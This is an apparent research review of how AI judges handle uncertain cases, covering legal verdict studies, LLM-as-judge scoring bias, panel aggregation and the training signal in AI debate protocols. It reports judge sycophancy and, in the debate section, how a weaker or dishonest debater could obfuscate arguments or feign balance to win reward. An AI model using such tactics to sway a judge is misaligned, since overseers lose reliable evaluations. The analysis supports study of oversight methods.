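| 52% | 84% | 97% |
| 55% | 99% | 12% |
| 60% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If the same judge could state a probability, it would report about 52% in every run. If it could award any amount, it might give the claimant about half the claim each time. The judge could therefore look erratic when it has to pick a winner, yet appear to compromise consistently when it can give an answer in between.

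Instability can also arise without any tendency to compromise. The models wrote out a legal analysis before choosing, and a small difference early in that analysis could lead to a confident conclusion for either side. One run might end at 90% for A and another at 90% for B. If such a judge could award any amount, it would award nearly everything in some runs and almost nothing in others. The expert's finding that each answer was sound when considered by itself fits this explanation at least as well.

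Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured only stability, which they distinguish from the confidence behind a single answer. An experimenter could test whether unstable verdicts reflect a close case or something more like a coin toss by asking the model for a credence in every run. Credences clustered around 50% would indicate a close case, while two clusters near 0% and 100% would indicate something more like a coin toss. Real courts do not tolerate coin tosses, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after using one to settle a child custody dispute.

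### The burden of proof

Courts decide in advance who loses if the evidence is balanced, so they can settle an even case without tossing a coin or splitting the difference. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely to be true than not. A judge who finds the claim exactly as likely to be true as false must therefore rule entirely for the defendant, and can admit to being undecided while doing so.

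Suppose a claimant demands $100,000 and there is a 60% chance that the defendant owes all of it and a 40% chance that he owes nothing.

| Award | Average error |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 |
| $60,000 | $48,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 |

The one-sided award has the smallest average error. If large errors do disproportionate harm, an award of $60,000 is better because it minimises the average squared error. At even odds, every award from nothing to the full claim has the same average error of $50,000, so by that measure the burden of proof does not reduce accuracy.

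A high burden of proof can also make a judge's drift towards the middle look like bias towards defendants. When the threshold is one half, a judge who shrinks credences still reaches the right verdict. But some claims require stronger proof. If the claimant needs a credence of 75%, a judge with a λ of 0.2 will find for the claimant only when the evidence warrants at least 81%. At a λ of 0.5, the evidence would have to be conclusive.

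### Complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange

A stricter view of the burden of proof can change many verdicts. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in 3 of 99 consumer disputes, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The disputes came from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Lemon sends some complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, an online service whose jurors are randomly selected members of the public. According to Wolters Kluwer, the models received the same decision rules as the human jurors and had to find for either the consumer or the company.

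The researchers then gave the same disputes to a newer version, Claude Opus 4.8. It picked a different winner in 11 cases, switching to the company in 10 of them, which left consumers with 5 wins. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time, so ordinary instability is unlikely to explain the shift.

In one of these cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 saw a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that customers must still prove their claims. It also considered the payment, which had gone to a legitimate payment processor, more consistent with a data breach elsewhere than with a failure by Lemon.

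The rules did not allow a judge to split the difference with a partial refund, such as $30. The two versions may have been about equally unsure what had happened and disagreed only about who should lose because of the doubt. The verdicts alone can't show whether Opus 4.8 had also become more cautious in the probabilities it assigned.

The human jurors' verdicts were closer to those of Opus 4.7, but this doesn't show which version was right, because nobody knows the correct answer in each dispute. A strict burden of proof is also harder to justify when the company holds the records that the customer would need.

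The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Federico Ast is the founder and chief executive of Kleros, William George is its research director, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend replacing single AI judges with large panels, which resembles the service Kleros already sells. This is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation, but less so about the counts, since they have released their data.

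### Advocates of unequal skill

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much the quality of the advocates affects the verdict. They took 15 cases that had divided appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each AI judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each of two models, and named a winner.

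A random draw decided which advocate argued which side, so each advocate should win about half the time if a judge ignored the arguments. The table shows six of the 20 judge set-ups.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, average over all pairings | Win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% |
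| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

The averages slightly overstate the effect, because the stronger advocate in each pairing is defined as the one who won more often. With about 100 trials per pairing, that advocate would win around 54% of the time by chance if the judge ignored the arguments. The effect in the most lopsided pairings is too large for this to explain.

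The advocates' skill hardly influenced GPT-5 nano, but this was probably because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Reversing the order of the parties changed more than half of its verdicts. When Suttle and Lillis gave the judges only an argument against their original decision, GPT-5 nano reversed its decision 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

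Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision much more often, in 55% of cases, when the conversation included that decision and a user then argued against it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They think two opposing advocates largely remove the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. A sycophantic judge might instead make a partial award to satisfy both sides if the rules allowed it, but these judges had to name one winner.

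The leading models usually favoured one side even in these hard cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had a statistically significant preference for one party in 73% to 87% of the cases, depending on the set-up. With about 40 trials per case, a preference of roughly two to one is enough to be significant, so some of these cases may have been fairly close.

The same models were also fairly consistent when they read no arguments. With each model's larger reasoning allowance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common verdict 97% of the time and GPT-5.1 93%. These figures are not comparable with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, which count a question as unstable if even one of 20 runs gives a different answer. If every answer had a 3% chance of departing from the usual verdict, 46% of questions would count as unstable by that measure.

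It is hard to say how far the verdicts should have moved. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when chance would produce about 90. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o the worst. Legal substance seems to have had some influence on the verdicts. In all eight tests, an advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often than a copy of itself that had not, but its win rate was only 51% to 68%.

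Judges may also compromise out of sympathy for the losing side. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In one version, precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges who read that version. Overall, the model followed precedent more strictly than the judges and showed no significant response to sympathy. It may therefore have one less reason to compromise than a human judge, but the experiment could not show compromise because the only options were to uphold or overturn the conviction.

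### Partial wins and shared custody

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a legal test with a middle verdict. It uses 657 Chinese civil cases, with each claim labelled as fully supported, partially supported or rejected by the court. Most claimants (60%) won something but not everything. Six models read the claims and the lists of evidence, predicted the facts the court would find, and then predicted its ruling on each claim.

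The table shows how often two of the models were right.

| Result in court | GPT-4o: no defence evidence → defence evidence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: no defence evidence → defence evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant won everything | 88% → 31% | 94% → 69% |
| Claimant won in part | 38% → 48% | 43% → 44% |
| Claimant lost | 30% → 72% | 19% → 51% |

Both models moved towards the defendant when the defendant had submitted evidence. This made their predictions more accurate when the claimant deserved to lose, but less accurate when the claimant deserved to win everything. GPT-4o's fall from 88% to 31% could come from giving each side something after seeing both sides' cases, but it could also come from trusting the defence too much and rejecting those claims outright. Cases with defence evidence may also be harder to predict.

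Other figures are evidence against routine splitting. In the cases that ended in a partial win, the court partially supported about 59% of the individual claims, so a judge who always chose the middle label would have been right about 59% of the time. Each of these models was right 44% of the time. Neither can have chosen the middle label every time, but accuracy alone does not show how often they chose it.

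The middle label, partial support, also covers anything from a token payment to nearly the full claim, so a correct label is weak evidence that a model would have chosen the right figure. In one such case, a landlord demanded 142,082 yuan from a restaurant and the court awarded 35,752, about a quarter of the claim.

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a Czech divorce to four models and let them choose a figure for how the parents should divide the children's time. Each version gave one parent a particular problem and was run 20 times. The table shows GPT-5 nano's average answers, with the range across four ways of naming that parent.

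| Problem | Share of the children's time for that parent |
|---|---|
| More than a million crowns of hidden debt | 46–50% |
| Depression | 45–49% |
| Gaming that disrupts sleep | 42–43% |
| Heavy drinking | 19–32% |
| Regular intravenous drug use | 13–18% |
| Repeatedly harming the children | 0–6% |

GPT-5 nano stayed near the middle when the problem had little bearing on childcare and moved to the extreme when the children were in danger, which suggests that it doesn't simply split the difference regardless of the facts. An equal split is also a reasonable starting point in Czech law, because the Constitutional Court treats alternating care as the default when both parents are suitable. The results don't show how the model would respond to opposing advocates, since neither parent made a demand or argued a case.

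In an accident case, a judge who divides the blame equally as a compromise can give the defendant a complete victory. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a rule under which victims lose all compensation if they are at least 50% at fault. With a loss of $100,000, a victim who is 49% at fault receives $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault receives nothing.

The random-offer test for wage disputes would work equally well for damages, but no published legal study seems to have varied both sides' demands. The parties' figures may matter most when a judge is unsure how much a loss was worth. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models with low confidence were susceptible to numbers in the prompt even when their original answers were accurate.

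### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, could provide evidence from real disputes. It drafts awards in two-party construction disputes using only documents. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. It could therefore have learned any tendency to compromise in those awards, although there is no public evidence that it did.

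The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and issues. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties can check the tool's summaries of their case but never see the draft award. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a compromise came from the model or the arbitrator, because they would need both the draft and the final award.

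Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The association planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later that year, but no extension or first award seems to have become public since. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that California has moved closer to banning arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

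A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, predicts the outcome of a dispute from one party's submission. A researcher with access could submit the same case several times with different demands to test whether the predicted award follows the party's figure. This would not test whether the tool compromises between two parties' figures, because only one party makes a submission.

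## Numerical scores and panels of language-model judges

Many AI judges score each answer separately, rather than comparing the two sides directly as a court does, and the higher score wins. If such a judge bunches its scores together, two answers can get the same score even when one is clearly better.

### How rounding creates ties

Suppose side A's case deserves 4.8 out of 5 and side B's deserves 4.2, but the judge must give whole-number scores. The table compares an accurate judge with one that pulls every score halfway towards 3, the middle of the scale.

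| | Side A | Side B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge, before rounding | 4.8 | 4.2 | A leads by 0.6 |
| Accurate judge, after rounding | 5 | 4 | A wins |
| Shrinking judge, before rounding | 3.9 | 3.6 | A leads by 0.3 |
| Shrinking judge, after rounding | 4 | 4 | tie |

Here A ties instead of winning because shrinkage narrows A's lead and rounding then erases it. Under a forced choice, shrinkage does not change a judge's picks. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, a lead of g points (less than 1) disappears with probability 1 − g. A lead of 0.6 therefore becomes a tie 40% of the time, and a lead of 0.3 does 70% of the time.

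### Clock drawings

The most detailed evidence that language models avoid the ends of a scale comes from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* compared scores from four language models with human scores on 597 drawings, about 100 at each level.

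GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100. The pattern recurred in 386 drawings from Thailand.

Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, because any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high. An image model trained on tens of thousands of scored clocks also moved 25.6% of the drawings towards the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. This difference is better evidence that GPT-5 tends towards middle scores than the raw error counts are.

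The audit's counts of 5s are weak evidence that GPT-5 was reluctant to give full marks. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 that deserved a 4, which suggests that it could not tell the two groups apart. A judge that recognised the best drawings but was reluctant to give full marks would save its few 5s for them. The 0s are more convincing evidence of reluctance. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings that deserved one and to only 2 that deserved a 1, so it could often see the difference but was too reluctant to give the lowest score.

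The researchers tested two other explanations by changing GPT-5's prompt. One was that the model lacked a reference for what a 0 or a 5 looks like, so they added 30 scored examples, five for each level. The other was that medical language made its scoring cautious, so they described the task as judging image quality.

| Prompt | Correct when the score should be 0 | Correct when it should be 5 | Average error (points) |
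|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The last row is good evidence against medical caution as the explanation. The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and only a little at the bottom, so uncertainty about the standard explains part of the effect. The audit concludes that the rest is intrinsic to the models and suggests that they learned it from human raters who dislike extreme scores, but does not test this suggestion.

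The effect on screening is smaller than the audit implies. It counts a patient as possibly impaired at a score of 3 or below, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 leaves the result of the screening unchanged. The serious screening errors were of another kind:

| Rater | Within one point of the human score | Impaired patients flagged | Unimpaired patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image model | 91% | 91% | 85% |
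| GPT-5 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 81% | 96% | 31% |

The last three models would have sent more than half of the unimpaired patients for unnecessary checks, but they missed very few impaired ones. Around the cut-off, they therefore erred mainly by scoring too harshly rather than by pulling scores towards the middle from both sides.

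### Favourite scores

A judge's scores can also cluster away from the middle of the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score several thousand answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. Clustering at 4 or 5 creates ties just as clustering at 3 would. If a judge gives half of all answers a 5, at least a quarter of randomly drawn pairs will tie.

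When Li and colleagues listed the scoring criteria from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores on one benchmark and the small model Qwen3-8B changed 46%. The models' overall mix of scores changed much less, except for Qwen3-8B's.

Results from essays and speeches also differ. In *MAGIC* (2025), the model Gemma 3 12B kept its essay scores near the middle, while human graders used the whole range. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) is closer to debate because its models scored persuasive speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches by people about 4, as human raters did, but gave some machine-written speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than the human raters. Averaging may explain part of this gap, since each human figure combined several people's scores, but Qwen-72B still did not avoid the low end of the scale.

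### Recovering what rounding removes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one, and the written score discards most of this information. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and gives another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and 40% of a 3. It will normally write 4 for both, although the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, propose using the average. They also ask for scores out of 100 and convert them back to the original scale. To test the method, they counted how often a model's separate scores conflicted with its side-by-side comparison of the same answers. A conflict could be a higher score for the answer that lost the comparison, or equal scores when the comparison had a winner. The conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

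The gain in accuracy was smaller. GPT-4o's new scores were closer than its old ones to the human-checked reference in 50.3% of cases on the five-point scale, which is hardly better than chance, and in 55.6% on the 100-point scale. The method recovers distinctions already present in the judge's probabilities, but it can't correct probabilities that are themselves bunched. It can even create a middle score, since equal probabilities for 1 and 5 average to 3.

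### Earlier scores as anchors

Numbers in the prompt can also shift a judge's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that scores from earlier evaluations had this effect on most of the models it tested. The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark of 4, attached to texts of fairly good quality. With these scores in the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points out of 5 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively. The prompt also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop.

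Simply averaging their own view with the earlier score would not explain the models' ratings. For one story, GPT-4.1 almost always gave a score beginning with 5 when it saw no earlier evaluation and one beginning with 4 when it saw one, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. A warning to ignore the earlier evaluation removed this effect, but seeing the evaluation still lowered the rating by as much as before. Asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger.

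Nobody seems to have tested two opposed anchors together. Each prompt in this experiment contained at most one earlier score, and all the earlier scores were low. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) used both high and low hints, but in separate prompts. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answer was higher with the higher hint. Li and colleagues also showed their judges one scored example at a time, and three of the five judges tended to repeat the example's score when it was between 1 and 4.

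In a dispute over an amount, the judge sees both sides' figures at once. If both figures pull the judge towards them equally strongly, the verdict could land near the midpoint even if the judge has no preference for compromise. If the first or last figure pulls harder, the verdict will lean towards that side. An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by showing the same judge the low figure alone, the high figure alone, and both figures in each order.

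### Combining the scores of a panel

Developers often use several judges to reduce the effect of one judge's habits. The rule they choose for combining the scores can create or remove a middle verdict. The table shows five panels of five judges. A majority means at least three judges gave the same score.

| Panel | Scores | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, most scores low | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
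| Divided, most scores high | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Divided, one judge in the middle | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3 | none |
| One dissenter | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Near agreement | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |

Three very different panels have the same mean, 3.4. A single extreme judge has little effect on the median, but in a divided panel one changed vote can move it from one end of the scale to the other. A lone compromiser can also set the median, as in the third panel, where four judges hold extreme views and the median is the fifth judge's score.

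The choice between the mean and the median can affect results. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses the median of three judges, partly because averaging two yes votes and one no gives a value that no judge gave. Switching to the mean would have changed two of its main measures by about 0.04 on average. According to *RoPoLL* (2026), an influential method for panels of language models used the mean without justifying it. *RoPoLL* recommends a form of the median that stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the judges are badly wrong.

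With an even number of judges, the median can create a compromise too. If four judges give 1, 1, 5 and 5, any figure from 1 to 5 is a median, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, 3. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found even splits without a unique median in 7% to 23% of cases, depending on the set of questions. It reports the lower and upper medians separately instead of a score between them.

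A majority vote can discard a correct middle verdict. Xu combined three judges on the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, and the majority wrongly picked a side on 28 of them. In almost half of those cases, one judge had correctly answered "conflicting" but was outvoted. When a single vote for "conflicting" was enough to decide the verdict, the panel picked a side on 15 claims. That rule would also let one overcautious judge impose a middle verdict on a claim with one-sided evidence.

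No rule for combining judgments helps much if the judges make the same mistakes, as panels made up of copies of one model seemed to do when they voted after debates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges, so agreement among such models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

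The human scores that researchers use to check AI judges often come from panels too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling the scores of people who disagree often makes language models appear to match or surpass human raters. One possible reason is that when two people score an answer 1 and 5, the pooled score is 3, so a model that always gives the middle score matches it exactly.

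### When judges negotiate

Developers can let the judges discuss their scores instead of just combining them with a formula. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a strict judge and a lenient judge score the same text from 1 to 5. The judges then read each other's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. Six small and mid-sized models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles.

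| Average score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Midpoint of the two | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Strict and lenient judges after negotiating | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges after negotiating | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The judges leaned towards the strict judge's score rather than splitting the difference. Their joint score was about 80% of the way from the lenient judge's score to the strict one's for essays, and about 70% for summaries. Scores dropped little when both judges were neutral, so discussion alone doesn't explain the drop.

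Part of the strict judge's advantage on the essays may come from the prompts. In English translation, the prompts said the strict judge "may raise" a score it had set too harshly, but ordered the lenient judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The instructions for summaries treated the two judges more evenly, and the joint score for summaries was only 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 for essays.

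GPT-4o-mini's average essay score fell from 3.08 to 2.45 during the discussion, while Gemma 3 27B's stayed close to 3.5. When Song and colleagues showed the judges each other's reasons but not each other's scores, their final scores were further apart and the average fell slightly more. Seeing each other's scores therefore helped the judges agree but did not cause the drop in scores.

The strict and lenient judges had assigned stances, like advocates, but no third party weighed their arguments. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes slightly closer to testing a judge who hears two advocates. The prompt encourages a critic to disagree, and the judge makes the final decision. After one exchange, the judge's verdicts depended more on irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when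 the order changed fell from 77% to 59% on one benchmark. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the judge moved towards the critic's scores.

Who talks to whom also affects whether a panel agrees. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) arranged 50 copies of a model in a ring and asked each to estimate a time of day. Each copy saw only its neighbours' estimates and was told to give them the same weight as its own. With low or medium reasoning effort, neighbours' estimates stayed close in all 20 main trials, but the estimates around the ring covered the whole clock. When the researchers rewired the connections at random, the whole panel agreed in all 25 main trials. Because the copies were told to average, their convergence isn't evidence that they favour compromise.

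In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave no such order. They had 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, with different attitudes to risk, play in pairs a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result.

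As in the human pairs, the cautious player became bolder and the bold one more cautious. But people responded about five times as strongly as the models to the distance between themselves and their partner. People also tended to move towards a partner who had moved towards them, while the models showed no detectable sign of this. The cautious player moved further than the bold one among the models, but less far among people. The models put more weight on their own rewards than people did, which may explain part of the models' movement.

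The midpoint rule gives a selfish player a reason to exaggerate, as it does in wage arbitration. If a player wants the pair to go to place 3 and their partner always chooses 7, the player gets closest by choosing 1. The models' moderation is therefore some evidence of accommodation, although it comes from a single model. Okada and colleagues' experiment had no judge or advocates, and the game's rules, rather than either player, set the midpoint.

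## What a middle-seeking judge does to a debate protocol

In the protocol Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge's verdict is also the training signal, so a pull towards the middle can affect both the result of the current debate and how the debaters argue in future. Suppose the judge shrinks its credences towards 1/2 by a fraction λ and uses them as rewards. If the evidence warrants a credence of p in side A, then A gets a reward of λ/2 + (1 − λ)p and B gets the remainder. The effects of λ described below are derived by algebra, and no published experiment seems to have varied λ on purpose. Debater-training experiments from 2026 bear indirectly on some of these effects.

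### A constant pull towards the middle

If λ is below 1 and the same in every debate, it does not change either side's best strategy, because a strategy with a higher average p still gives A a higher average reward. The debaters lose all reason to argue well only at λ = 1, where each side earns one half whatever it says.

A middle-seeking judge reduces the reward for arguing well. At λ = 0.5, an argument that raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases A's reward by only 0.05. Whether this slows learning depends on how the judge delivers its verdict.

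A judge that reports its credence without noise causes no delay. Anyone who knows λ can recover the credence p by subtracting λ/2 from the report and dividing the result by 1 − λ. For example, when λ = 0.5, a report of 0.65 gives p = 0.8. If the judge rounds its report or adds other noise, this calculation magnifies that noise.

Many judges only name a winner, and chance may then play a part. The number of debates it takes to detect a small advantage is proportional to the variance of the reward divided by the square of the advantage. There are two simple ways in which shrinkage could enter:

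- **Random ties.** The judge calls a tie in a fraction λ of debates, which pays each side one half, and otherwise picks A with probability p. In a near-even debate, the advantage and the variance both fall by a factor of 1 − λ, so training needs about 1/(1 − λ) times as many debates.
- **Sampled verdicts.** The judge picks A with a probability equal to its shrunken credence. The advantage falls by the same factor, but the variance stays at about one quarter, so training needs about 1/(1 − λ)² times as many debates.

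Suppose a better argument raises A's warranted chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and the trainer wants A's average lead to be twice its standard error.

| Judge | Debates needed | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, picks A with probability p | 400 | 1 |
| λ = 0.5, random ties | 800 | 2 |
| λ = 0.5, sampled verdicts | 1,600 | 4 |

These multiples are for near-even debates. The multiples are larger when one side has a much stronger case, because an accurate judge then picks the same side almost every time, while a shrinking judge keeps adding noise. At p = 0.95, a λ of 0.5 multiplies the number of debates needed by about 6 with random ties and 17 with sampled verdicts.

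A judge that always picks the likelier side avoids the problem, because shrinkage never moves a credence across one half. Irving and colleagues' experiment used such a judge, a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Each debater claimed that a hidden image showed a particular digit, and the two took turns revealing six pixels in total. The debater whose claim the network scored higher won. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, although the network identified only 59.4% of images correctly from six random pixels. Any constant λ below 1 would have left these results unchanged.

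Language models usually fall between always picking the likelier side and sampling a verdict, since the same model may give different verdicts on the same transcript. Irving and colleagues note that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can act as smooth scores. Collecting more votes on each debate recovers some of the lost precision and takes less compute than staging new debates. If a judge's votes followed its shrunken credence with λ = 0.5, a trainer would need 32 votes on a near-even debate to get as much information as 8 votes from an accurate judge.

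### A pull that grows when the debate looks balanced

A judge may shrink more when both sides seem to have a good case. Let b measure how balanced the debate looks, and let λ rise with b. A's reward is then λ(b)/2 + (1 − λ(b))p. If b increases while p stays the same, the first term rises by λ′/2 per unit of b and the second falls by λ′p, where λ′ is the rate at which λ rises. The net change is:

change in A's reward per unit of apparent balance = λ′(½ − p)

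This is positive whenever p is below one half, so the side with the weaker case gains by making the debate look balanced, and the stronger side loses the same amount.

Suppose the evidence in a debate warrants a credence of only 0.2 in A. If the debate looks clear and λ is 0.2, the judge gives A 0.26. If A makes the debate look evenly matched and λ rises to 0.6, the judge gives A 0.38, even though A's case is no stronger.

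A may even gain from an argument that damages its case. Suppose λ is 0.5 and p is 0.2, so A earns 0.35. A confusing argument lowers p to 0.15 but makes the debate look more balanced, which raises λ to 0.6. A then earns 0.36. If λ were constant, A would have earned less by making the same argument.

Since λ can't exceed 1, apparent balance alone never lifts the weaker side above one half. If the debaters choose which answers to defend, as in the original protocol, the better-supported answer still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. The side defending the worse answer also learns to confuse the judge instead of conceding.

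*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a related problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in its case in a subclaim that is easy to produce but extremely hard to refute. This would be a problem even for a judge with λ = 0, because the judge cannot find the flaw and its evidence therefore warrants a credence nearer one half. A judge whose λ rises when the debate looks balanced makes the problem worse, because it also rewards arguments that only look hard to settle.

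Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in their 2026 experiment, in which a critic attacked another player's solutions to mathematics problems. The critic repeatedly complained that a problem's wording was ambiguous, for example about whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won it some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Since the reward was the share of votes, a complaint that swayed three votes earned 0.375, but would have earned nothing under a single majority verdict. The observation fits the formula, but it doesn't show that the judge tended towards the middle, because those few votes may have been mistakes.

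### Verdicts between two numbers

If the debaters' answers are numbers and the judge may choose a figure between them, a debater can gain by exaggerating, as a party can in conventional wage arbitration.

Whether a middle-seeking judge encourages exaggeration depends on how the debaters are rewarded. Suppose the facts support 60, debater A says 50, and the judge gives equal weight to the facts and to the midpoint of the two answers. If B says 70, the verdict is 60. If B says 90, the verdict is 65, so B gains from exaggerating if a higher verdict earns it more. If the reward goes instead to whichever debater is closer to the verdict, B ties at 70 and loses at 90. The verdict always lies on the same side of the midpoint as the figure the facts support, so the debater closer to that figure wins as long as the judge gives the facts some weight. A trainer can therefore let the judge name any figure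 and still discourage exaggeration by rewarding the debater closer to the verdict, though this is untested.

*LLM-judged policy debates*, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, describes how a graded verdict might work. Hanson thinks language models repeat conventional wisdom when asked about a policy, even though they have learned expert findings that conflict with it. In his draft process, two debaters and a model each first state a position on a policy claim. A position is a summary of under 100 words and may include a score from 0 to 100. The debaters then submit analyses of up to about 2,000 words that cite expert sources, and the model replies with its own analysis and a revised position. After three such cycles, the model's last position is the verdict.

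A judge in this process could be drawn to 50, to the midpoint of the debaters' scores, and to its own first score. Because the model states a position before it reads the analyses, observers can see how far it moves, but not whether it moved far enough, since most policy claims have no known answer to check against. Hanson suggests that the participants might first train the model on an agreed framework, such as economic efficiency, which would make a score of 70 easier to interpret and dispute. Nobody seems to have tested the proposal.

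### What the training experiments rewarded

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win reading-comprehension debates against copies of themselves. Judges answered more accurately after this training. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the most detailed test so far of debate as a training method. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the solver, who wrote a solution, and the critic, who attacked it. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Each of its eight votes had to go to the solver or the critic, with no ties, and the two players split the reward in proportion to their votes.

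| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic. Developers usually can't measure accuracy on the tasks for which they need a judge, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

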